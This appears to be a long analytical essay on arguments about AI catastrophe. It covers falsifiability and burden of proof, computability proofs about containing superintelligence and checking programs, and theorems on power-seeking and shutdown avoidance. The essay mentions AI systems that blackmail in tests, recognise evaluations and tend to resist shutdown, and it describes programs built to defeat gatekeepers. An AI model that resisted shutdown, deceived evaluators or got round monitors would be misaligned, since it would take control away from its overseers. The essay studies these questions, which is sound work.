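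In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) recommends using several "anchors", classes of things that broadly resemble future AI. The first two are current machine learning and humans. Future systems will presumably acquire abilities that people have and present systems lack, although comparisons with humans have a mixed record at best. The third is the ideal optimizer, an imaginary agent that pursues its objective perfectly. Bostrom's AI that turns the planet into paperclip factories comes from asking what such an agent would do. Steinhardt values this anchor because it often contradicts the other two.

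He gives one thought experiment that he finds useful. Suppose an AI came to do most of its learning on the job, from what it reads and experiences, rather than in training. Its behaviour would then depend less on its developers' training and more on whatever drives it happened to have. The change could be sudden, because learning on the job is faster than training. Nobody would predict this from a graph of past performance. The thought experiment doesn't show that the drives would be bad, but it gives researchers something specific to look for.

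Steinhardt acknowledges that thought experiments are good for identifying large problems but poor for working out details. Early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities. He also thinks people who rely on the ideal optimizer become too pessimistic because they neglect helpful facts about neural networks, such as their tendency to generalise in natural ways.

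In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt assigns numerical weights to different sources of evidence. He gives current machine learning 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, evolution 0.5 and humans 0.3. He would accept twice as much weight on thought experiments as on current systems, but he considers 5 to 1 in either direction indefensible. These weights are themselves intuitions, and one reader objected that they mean little without a specific question. Current systems are surely a better guide to whether next year's model will flatter its users than to whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown. Still, ignoring either current systems or thought experiments altogether seems hard to justify.

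### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's case fails this test. They say a theory about today's training methods ought to have testable consequences for today's systems, and that one with consequences only for future superintelligence is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as proof.

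Part of Barnett and colleagues' complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with this all along. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be plotting to poison everyone, but that theory isn't plausible without specific evidence of a plot.

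One reply is that optimistic predictions are just as untested. The claim that people will keep control of a superintelligence also concerns a system that doesn't exist, and a well-behaved chatbot can neither confirm it nor refute the opposite claim. This is right, but it doesn't excuse a theory that would fit any observation. An optimist or pessimist who can name an observation that would change their mind is in a better position than an opponent who can't.

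A second reply is that people can judge a theory by its assumptions before they can test its main prediction. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* defends this approach against the related accusation that worrying about AI looks like a religion. Its example is the Wright brothers. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason, without looking at the physics and engineering, would have lost money. The example is fair, but the brothers' supporters could draw on physics already tested on other objects, while assumptions about AI, such as how training shapes motives, are much less settled. Researchers can test some of these assumptions now, and a pessimist whose assumptions kept failing those tests should become less pessimistic.

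Some pessimists have explained why early tests would not have changed their minds much. In the appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Ajeya Cotra agreed that it would be extremely valuable to know what would be major evidence against her view. But she found it difficult to describe a realistic near-term experiment that would provide it, because models at the time lacked the creativity and situational awareness to behave well for strategic reasons during training. She offered a deliberately extreme comparison to aliens who expect a human spaceship in ten years and have only mice to experiment on.

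Cotra's reason was a fair excuse when models were weak, but it becomes less convincing as they improve. Models now regularly recognise when they are being evaluated, so experiments on them ought to be more informative than experiments on earlier models. Someone who accepted her reason should by now be able to name results that would change their mind.

### How far an observation should move anyone

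The likelihood ratio makes the dispute more precise. It is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

A person updates on an observation by multiplying their earlier odds on the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the claim is that a superintelligence built with today's methods would escape its makers' control. Ann gives this a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour, and Ben gives it 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. (All the numbers here are invented.) They see that a chatbot has been polite and helpful all year. Both expected this, Ann because she thinks a weak system would behave well whatever a strong one might do later. If both put the probability of such a year at 95% whether or not the claim is true, the likelihood ratio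 is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so Ann stays at 80% and Ben at 20%.

Then they test a more capable model that can disable its own off switch to finish a task. They agree beforehand that the model has a 30% chance of disabling the switch if the claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Ann, starting at 80% | Ben, starting at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot behaves well all year | 0.95/0.95 = 1 | 80% | 20% |
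| The model disables the switch | 0.30/0.10 = 3 | 92% | 43% |
| The model leaves the switch alone | 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78 | 76% | 16% |

If Ann would count a disabled switch as support for her worry, she has to become somewhat less worried when the model leaves the switch alone. This seems to me the fair part of the unfalsifiability charge. Someone who counts bad incidents as evidence can't treat good behaviour as irrelevant, unless that behaviour was equally likely whether or not the worry was justified.

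A generous coworker and a poisoner might be about equally likely to bring the cookies, so the cookies are weak evidence of which one brought them. Suspecting poison is silly because poisoners are so rare among coworkers, and everyone has known enough coworkers to be sure of that. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligences, so the starting odds that settle the question for a coworker are in dispute for a superintelligence.

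A likelihood ratio also depends on which rival explanation people have in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say the list fits their theory of alien drives far better than the theory that making AIs nice is easy. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are distinctly human, so the list fits a theory of human drives even better. Both comparisons could be correct, but neither settles whether people could control such AIs, since people with ordinary drives have often been hard to remove from power.

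### Who has to prove what

When the likelihood ratios are close to 1, people's beliefs barely change, and the argument tends to turn to who bears the burden of proof. Yampolskiy places it on the optimists. In *I'm an AI expert* (2023), an opinion piece for The Hill, he writes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before investing in a solution, and that nobody has done this for AI control. In his 2020 paper, he says that only a mathematical proof that safe AI is at least theoretically possible could definitively disprove his findings.

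In practice, computer scientists sometimes rely on claims they haven't proved. Nobody has proved that the encryption protecting bank transfers is hard to break, but banks use it because decades of attacks have failed. Nobody has that kind of feedback for superintelligence.

Yampolskiy also says that the absence of a proof "speaks loudly" about the dangers, but it is weak evidence. A general proof of controllability would be very hard to produce even if control were possible, because researchers still disagree about what control means. The absence of a proof is therefore nearly as probable if control is possible as if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

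Barnett and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe, because they consider extinction an extreme thesis that needs strong evidence. They point out that people made cars, planes and electricity safer by using them, watching for problems and fixing what went wrong. This record is a reasonable place to start, but people could try again after those technologies failed. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI that a demonstrated ability to prevent a critical incident today offers no assurance of control over more capable systems. Present successes can still be some evidence of future control, even if they don't assure it.

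Suppose Ann and Ben pool everything they know and agree that a planned system has a 10% chance of escaping control. Under Yampolskiy's rule, its makers shouldn't build it, because they haven't shown that they can control it. But the work would go ahead if critics instead had to show that catastrophe was more likely than not. More argument about the evidence won't resolve this conflict between the rules unless it changes the estimate a lot.

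The choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse. Stopping a system that would have been safe would deprive people of its benefits, perhaps for years, while building one that escapes could be irreversible. That is a good reason to demand more than a 90% chance of success before going ahead, but it is not evidence that the system will escape.

The standard also has to be one that somebody could meet. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023), in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, want companies to prove that their products are safe, and they say that merely probabilistic confidence is unacceptable when the stakes are this high. But they also say that people can only ever have probabilistic confidence in software. Every company would therefore fail, including one whose system was perfectly safe, so a regulator would learn nothing about the system from that failure.

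## Proofs that no checker can clear every safe program

A regulator who demanded proof of safety would need a way to check it, and the obvious one is a program that reads an AI's code and reports whether running it would be safe. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that programs which check other programs have limits that faster computers can't remove. Some authors have concluded from this that nobody could contain a superintelligence. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, which is mostly old, but people disagree about how far it applies to an AI that someone might build.

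### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number doesn't. The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing proved that it is undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer in every case. The proof is short:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. It takes the code of any program and an input, and it always answers "stops" or "runs forever" correctly.
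2. That person can then write another program, G. It takes the code of a program and uses the checker to find out what that program does when its input is its own code. If the checker's answer is "stops", G goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", G stops.
3. Now run G on its own code. If the checker's answer about G is "stops", G loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", G stops. The checker is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

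Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because it uses the diagonal entries of a table with every program down the side and every program's code along the top. Each of these entries pairs a program with its own code.

G defeats only the checker it contains. A different checker may classify G correctly, though somebody could write another program to defeat that one. The theorem therefore rules out a single method that works for every program, but it doesn't identify any program that nobody can understand.

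In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to nearly everything else programs do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on a program's results, no checker can tell correctly for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting.

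### From halting to harm

The best-known application to AI is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They start with assumptions that favor the optimist, including a precise definition of harm. They then describe a checker, Harm, which takes a program and its input and determines whether running the program would harm people. A second program, Control, blocks whatever Harm flags and lets everything else run.

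The proof that nobody could write Harm, a perfect harm-checker, uses a program named HaltHarm. HaltHarm takes any program T and an input I, runs T on I in isolation from the outside world, and then executes an instruction that harms people. T can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, and HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T finishes, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T stops on I. Checking HaltHarm with Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Harm would thus solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

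This result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. If such a machine ran whatever program it found in its input, judging the machine in every situation would require judging every program. Most of the later criticism concerns this linking assumption.

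The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also assumes that a harmful instruction would work, which it wouldn't in a well-contained system. They prove that perfect prediction of harm is impossible, but a secure box doesn't depend on prediction. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained", the title of their paper, therefore claims more than they prove.

The text of the paper is more careful. It allows for approximate checks, provided people accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) made no such concession when they first circulated the paper. The concession changes the conclusion a great deal, because nobody expects an error rate of exactly zero from a bridge or a vaccine. They add that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees or harm, but doubt that this would hold for superintelligence. That doubt may be justified,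 but it is an intuitive argument, not part of the theorem.

They also use "busy beavers" to try to convey how hard checking would be in practice. Among all programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before stopping. For machines with only five internal states, the record-holder at the time ran for 47,176,870 steps, and researchers had been unable to analyze about 40 rival machines. A superintelligence would be far more complicated, so they expect it to be harder to judge. But a busy beaver is by definition the most extreme program of its size, and there is no reason to expect an AI to be like that. An online collaboration also solved the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem is undecidable.

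The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, gave the public a simpler version of the argument. In it, Iyad Rahwan, one of the paper's authors, explains that people might not know whether a containment program was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it, which would make the program unusable. This is true of a checker that may run forever, but a checker can avoid the problem by refusing any program it hasn't cleared by the end of the day.

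### Three rules for a gatekeeper

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, starts from a more practical situation. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper has to decide from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper knows the rules exactly and may take unlimited time, but must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle considers three rules, each on its own:

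| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: the program never performs a forbidden action, such as opening a safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: the report it publishes reads the same whichever of two secret memos it received | No | No |
| Response: every customer eventually gets an answer | No | No |

If a program violates the safety rule by opening the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen, and others can check the finding by running it for the same number of steps. Compliance is harder to confirm, because a program that hasn't opened the safe after a thousand steps may still open it at step 1,001.

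For many safe programs, there is better evidence of safety than watching them run, but such evidence can't exist for all of them. Suppose every safe program had a certificate of safety that a machine could check. For any program T, we could write a second program that runs T in isolation and does something unsafe once T stops. We could then find out whether T stops by running it while searching through all possible certificates for the second program. Either T would stop, or the second program would be safe and the search would eventually find its certificate. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

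For confidentiality, the gatekeeper may be unable to confirm even a violation. Two reports that match so far may differ later, and a report that has ended looks the same as one whose next line is slow to arrive. For response, one customer getting an answer today doesn't show whether the next one will, and a customer without an answer may only need to wait longer.

A short, readable program can be impossible to clear for now because its safety depends on unsolved mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved it, and searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no exception. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds an exception. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true, so clearing it for good requires proving the conjecture.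 In his tests, a checker that monitored this program for a million steps found nothing wrong. The same kind of checker took 1,001 steps to catch a program based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. If somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture, gatekeepers will be able to clear this program, but the theorem guarantees that any gatekeeper will still be unable to clear some other safe programs.

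Pérez-Acle also shows how to write such a program for any given gatekeeper. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A gatekeeper that never clears an unsafe program can't issue that certificate, because issuing it would make the program unsafe. So the program searches forever and never opens the safe, which means it is safe, but the gatekeeper never clears it. The program needs to be only a fixed amount longer than the gatekeeper's checking code, about 940 characters for the four simple checkers he tried.

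Some rules avoid the problem. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm every case of compliance with a rule about visible behaviour only if, for each complying program, some finite record of events establishes compliance whatever happens later. "Publish a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, because nothing the program does later can undo it. Rules containing "never" or "always eventually" do not meet this condition. People who write rules for AI agents can therefore sometimes make compliance checkable by requiring a visible action instead of forbidding one. But much of what people fear from AI is hard to restate as a required visible action.

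### What a time limit changes

Real systems usually cut a program off after a while. If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within its first T steps, a checker can get every case right by running the program for T steps in a sealed-off environment and watching. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right can't be much faster.

His proof is another diagonal argument. For any fast checker, there is a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the verdict is "safe", the program opens the safe, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it does nothing. Any verdict that leaves the program time to act is therefore wrong. A checker can avoid this only by using about the whole time limit, so that the program can't act on the verdict. Pérez-Acle tried this against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The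 checker that ran the program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that ran the program for half the time, one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction and one that flipped a coin.

This matters less for actions that a monitor can recognise and stop in time. If perfect prediction takes about as much computation as running the program, the gatekeeper can skip the prediction, run the program in a sandbox and block the forbidden action when the program attempts it. A monitor can stop a program from opening a safe this way, but it may not be able to stop the program from talking a guard into opening it.

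### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper rarely needs a correct verdict on every program. There are programs that people need, programs that are dangerous, and a great many others whose refusal would bother nobody. Pérez-Acle's admission theorem makes use of this. Let P be the set of all permitted programs and O the set of those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper then needs a set A of admitted programs such that

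O ⊆ A ⊆ P

A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this job exactly when, for some such A, a program can always decide whether something is a member. If the gatekeeper may leave some programs waiting forever, it is enough for a program to eventually confirm each member of A.

If the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program, O is the same as P and the task is again impossible. The task can be easy if the gatekeeper has to admit only a few simple kinds of program. For example, if people need only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise those from their text and refuse everything else.

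Several systems already work on this principle. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core through eBPF, which admits only those its verifier can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the receiving system checks, so whoever wrote the program has to find the proof. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum takes the other approach and limits how much computing each transaction may do.

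### How often the problem arises

To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated computer, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% broke the safety rule, and most of those did so within a few steps. An 8-step test caught every unsafe program at the shortest length but missed 30.2% of those at the longest. For the longest programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs at any length.

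For confidentiality, running the test for more than 64 steps did not make it more accurate. It still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the program's length. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, the program published the same endless sequence whichever memo it received, but faster for one memo than for the other, so one report was ahead whenever the test stopped.

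He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs seldom delay a violation for long, while a program written to defeat a particular checker succeeds every time. This is reassuring about accidents, but less so about an AI that is trying to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper, because it would write adversarial programs on purpose. Even then, a gatekeeper that admits only what it can prove safe would never admit an unsafe program, though it might have to refuse many programs. The percentages don't apply to real software, since no programmer or AI writes random strings of instructions.

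### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's argument from the order "Disobey!" seems related to these proofs. He says it was inspired by Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the liar paradox, "This sentence is false." He distinguishes the order from one that is merely impossible to carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because following the order "Disobey!" breaks it.

The proof that nothing can obey every order applies equally to a butler or a dog, so it doesn't depend on intelligence or get stronger as AI improves. The halting problem is different because somebody could run the program G, and it would either stop or not, so the checker gets something wrong. No behaviour would count as obeying "Disobey!", so a better AI couldn't obey it either.

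Yampolskiy applies the paradox only to explicit control and argues informally against the other three kinds, so the paradox can't support his broader conclusion that people can never have both complete control and safety.

### All programs and one program

In February 2021, a month after Alfonseca and colleagues' paper appeared, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts their theorem but rejects their conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even verified that an operating system meets its specification.

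Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, so they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER replies that people could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that it is unclear why a superintelligence would want to. The problems people care about are not arbitrary, and neither are the programs that help solve them. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program step by step. That doesn't make people unpredictable in principle, because they choose what to work on for reasons.

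This seems right, and it defeats the claim that computability theory alone makes a safe superintelligence impossible. CSER acknowledges that AI systems can still be very hard to predict in practice, which it calls "a great potential source of risk".

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no method can check every possible AI. They propose that engineers start from a few components proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. Engineers could build infinitely many provably safe systems this way, without having to judge any others.

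One of their designs adds a filter to an AI that always finishes its computation. The filter tests each output against a formal definition of what is acceptable and replaces any that fails with a harmless dummy, so the combined system always meets the definition. But the value of this guarantee depends on the definition, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing one that captures what people value is the main practical difficulty. A filter that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many outputs that are each acceptable alone.

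### Properties that Rice's theorem doesn't cover

A more technical objection is that some authors use Rice's theorem where it doesn't apply. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to argue that people might not know when superintelligence had arrived, because no checker could decide whether a machine is intelligent. Fox replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) that the theorem covers only a program's results, and intelligence probably depends on speed too. People would have thought ChatGPT less intelligent if it had taken a year to answer each question, however good the answers were.

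Fox makes the same point about containment. A machine could write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then produce the same output as a harmless machine. Anyone watching the memory could have read the secret, so the two machines differ in how well they keep secrets even though their outputs are identical. If containment covers such leaks, Rice's theorem doesn't show that containment is undecidable.

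The objection removes one proof, but it doesn't make a perfect checker possible. The main proof by Alfonseca and colleagues doesn't use Rice's theorem, and their construction seems to work for Fox's definition too. If a program runs T without touching any secret, then publishes a secret if T stops, it is contained only if T never stops. Fox himself suspects that containment is undecidable, but part of his reason is that Yudkowsky talked gatekeepers into releasing him in the AI-box games. Those games are evidence about human guards, not about whether a program can answer a mathematical question in every case.

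In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) also applies Rice's theorem to general intelligence, and concludes that no procedure, including one the AI runs on itself, can certify it in every case. However, his definition covers only agents that stay within fixed limits on time and computing power. Rice's theorem concerns programs without such limits, so his conclusion needs more argument than he gives.

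### Trained networks and the price of refusal

CSER's reply works best for software that people write with verification in mind. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and training sets their billions of parameters without aiming to make proofs easy. Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt that a machine restricted in this way could still be used against epidemics or poverty.

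A neural network is hard to verify because it has so many possible inputs, not because of the halting problem. As Melo and colleagues point out, a standard network does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input and then stops. Its inputs also have a fixed maximum size, so in principle people could test every one. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. At eight bits per character, a 100-character prompt has 800 bits, which allows more than 10^240 different prompts. Melo and colleagues mention a more efficient method that divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, but they don't show that it would work for a large model.

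An agent runs the network in a loop, which brings back the original problem because nothing guarantees that the loop will end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to finish after a set number of steps. The counter restores the guarantee but rules out open-ended work.

A gatekeeper that refuses whatever it can't clear is safe, but it also turns away some safe programs. Pérez-Acle measured how often this happens by examining every possible machine of a very simple kind with three, four and five internal states. A crude gatekeeper that admits only machines without the forbidden instruction let through 71.9% of the safe ones at three states and 47.3% at five. For confidentiality, the corresponding share fell from 35.3% to 10.9% with a gatekeeper that admits only machines that publish nothing. He also tested more careful methods on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions.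 They certified 98.2% for safety without error, but for confidentiality they certified only 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish.

The figures come from tiny programs, but the contrast between the rules probably matters for AI. Forbidding one recognisable action excludes few useful programs, while forbidding any contact with secrets excludes every program that has to read a secret to do its job, such as one that processes medical records. A company that loses much of its AI's usefulness to a rule will be tempted to loosen it, and a competitor may already have done so.

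A checker may reject fewer safe programs when the AI itself writes them. A gatekeeper can require the AI to write programs in a form that is easy to check, or to supply a proof with each one, and a more capable AI should find this easier. But this would verify only the programs, not the AI that wrote them. Separate proofs address whether people can design whole systems to be verifiable.

### Real machines are finite

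Turing's proof allows programs unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has at most 2^m different states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever. Anyone who watched it for 2^m steps would therefore know everything it could ever do, including whether it halts.

This is correct but of little practical use. Melo and colleagues suggest that 2^80 steps might be tractable and that 2^1,000,000 is not, and a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, much less memory than a cheap phone has. Pérez-Acle proves that shortcuts can't always help. For machines with m bits, any checker that is always right must take on the order of 2^m steps on some short program. Such a checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it judges. These results cover only the worst case, so they don't rule out a quick and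 correct verdict on a program designed to be simple.

Gumbau Mezquita offers a different reply to the point about finite machines. He accepts that people can, in principle, check one machine with a fixed amount of memory. But an AI that rewrites itself or moves to new hardware won't remain that machine, so he asks for a guarantee that covers finite machines of every size. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 rules out a general method for this. A finite machine large enough to hold a program's entire run exists only if the program stops, so a method that covered all finite machines would have to solve the halting problem.

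He then proves that no general method can tell whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. This is a useful warning against treating a safety certificate as permanent. He concludes that only a system which has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate, and that adding supervisors doesn't help, because each supervisor would need checking too. That conclusion goes beyond the theorem in the way CSER objected to. A system that switches among a thousand programs that people have already proved safe keeps changing its behaviour and stays provably safe. Such a system might be too limited to count as general intelligence, but how limited it would have to be is an engineering question that the theorem doesn't settle.

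### Which claim the proofs support

These proofs support only one of the four claims that make up "a smarter system would be hard to contain", namely that people could not verify beforehand that an advanced AI is safe. They show only that no single method can clear every safe program without ever clearing an unsafe one. Whether people could verify the particular AI they want to build depends on how they build it.

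The proofs don't support the claim that an AI could get out if it tried, because HaltHarm does harm only through an instruction that its authors assumed would work. They also provide no evidence about whether an AI would try, since none of the programs in them has aims of its own. They do show a limit on how well weaker overseers could check an AI's work, since no overseer can be both fast and right in advance about every program. But an overseer could still watch a program as it runs and stop it at the first forbidden action, provided that the overseer can recognise that action and block it in time.

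## Theorems about whether capable agents seek power

Another family of theorems is about agents that have aims, unlike the programs in the computability proofs. These theorems describe what most possible aims would lead an agent to do.

### The idea before the mathematics

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out an early version of the argument that capable agents seek power in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and grab resources, unless its designers took special care. Nobody would have to program this in, because the robot can't win games while it is switched off. He called these drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", a line that Clark (2026) quotes in *The Veto Variable*.

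Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence became the standard one. He wrote that some things would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better, better technology and more resources. Later writers often group these as "power".

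Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, regardless of how those objectives arose. But the claim that power is useful for "a wide range of goals" is vague, and nobody had explained how to count goals.

### Turner's model

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) states the idea that capable agents seek power precisely enough to prove theorems about it. The paper uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. A policy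 specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward possible. The paper uses optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front converts the total into something like reward per step.

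Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end gets that one state's reward, so its power is 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the better one, so its power is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of two draws.

### Four outcomes and one off switch

Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. The AI cares only about the long run, and its reward for each of the four outcomes is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so there is a 3/4 probability that the best one requires staying on. If staying on let the AI choose among 99 outcomes, the probability would be 99%.

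The AI in this example usually stays on because the outcome it most prefers is usually one it can reach by staying on, not because it values survival itself.

AI developers don't choose rewards at random, but a version of the result holds without that assumption. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in six of these and to one of the other outcomes in 18, so staying on is again best in three-quarters of the cases.

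Turner and colleagues generalise this with a symmetry argument. They call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. Whenever shutdown is optimal for one member of the orbit, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the other outcomes produces a member for which staying on is optimal. The same swap never turns two different members into the same one, so shutdown is optimal for no more members of the orbit than staying on is. The argument works whenever the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger.

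Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player immediately, the game ends in one final state, whereas a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, an optimal player that gives enough weight to future rewards therefore avoids dying immediately.

The claim that optimal agents tend to seek power is not true by definition. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state has more power than another (3/4 against 2/3). When rewards are drawn at random, however, going to the more powerful state is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour under most reward functions.

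### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the world, and that they had not proved anything about superintelligent AI. They also noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the reward functions in an orbit aren't equally likely in practice.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) is one of two later papers that tried to get closer to real systems. It does not require the agent to be optimal. Its result applies if changing the agent's goal can redirect its choices, and if there are more ways to redirect it towards one set of options than another. Many imperfect decision-makers meet this condition. A machine that always stops when someone presses a button fails it, because changing the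 machine's reward function does not change that behaviour.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what goals an agent might learn in training. Their example is the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the rewards were consistent with both "get the coin" and "get to the end". When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar consider every reward function that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and assume the agent learns one of these at random.

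They then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. It collects the reward for the shutdown state only once, but it can return repeatedly to some of the other states. Suppose there are three such states, and repeated visits to whichever one the agent chooses are worth twice that state's reward after discounting. If the learned goal gives 10 to shutdown and 4, 2 and 1 to the others, shutting down earns 10 and the best alternative earns 8, so the agent shuts down. If the 10 and the 4 are swapped, shutting down earns 4 and staying on earns 20, so the agent stays on. It also stays on if the 10 is swapped with the 2 or the 1.

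These swaps don't change any reward the agent received in training, because the agent never encountered the states involved. So for each goal that favours shutdown there are three that don't, and all four fit the training equally well. With n such states, the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), which for three states is again 3/4.

Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, one of which is that an agent in the new situation can't reach any state it saw in training. Their set-up also makes the shutdown state new to the agent, so the theorem doesn't cover an AI whose developers made shutdown part of its training.

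The hardest assumption to accept is that training chooses at random among the goals that fit the training rewards. In CoinRun, training leaves the rewards for new states open, so the fitting goals include ones that would make the agent stand still or run backwards once somebody moves the coin. The real agent ran to the end of the level, which an agent with a randomly chosen goal would seldom do, so training evidently favours some fitting goals over others. The theorem might still be right that agents tend to avoid shutdown, even if it predicts nothing else about them, but only if the goals training favours also produce that tendency, which the proof doesn't show.

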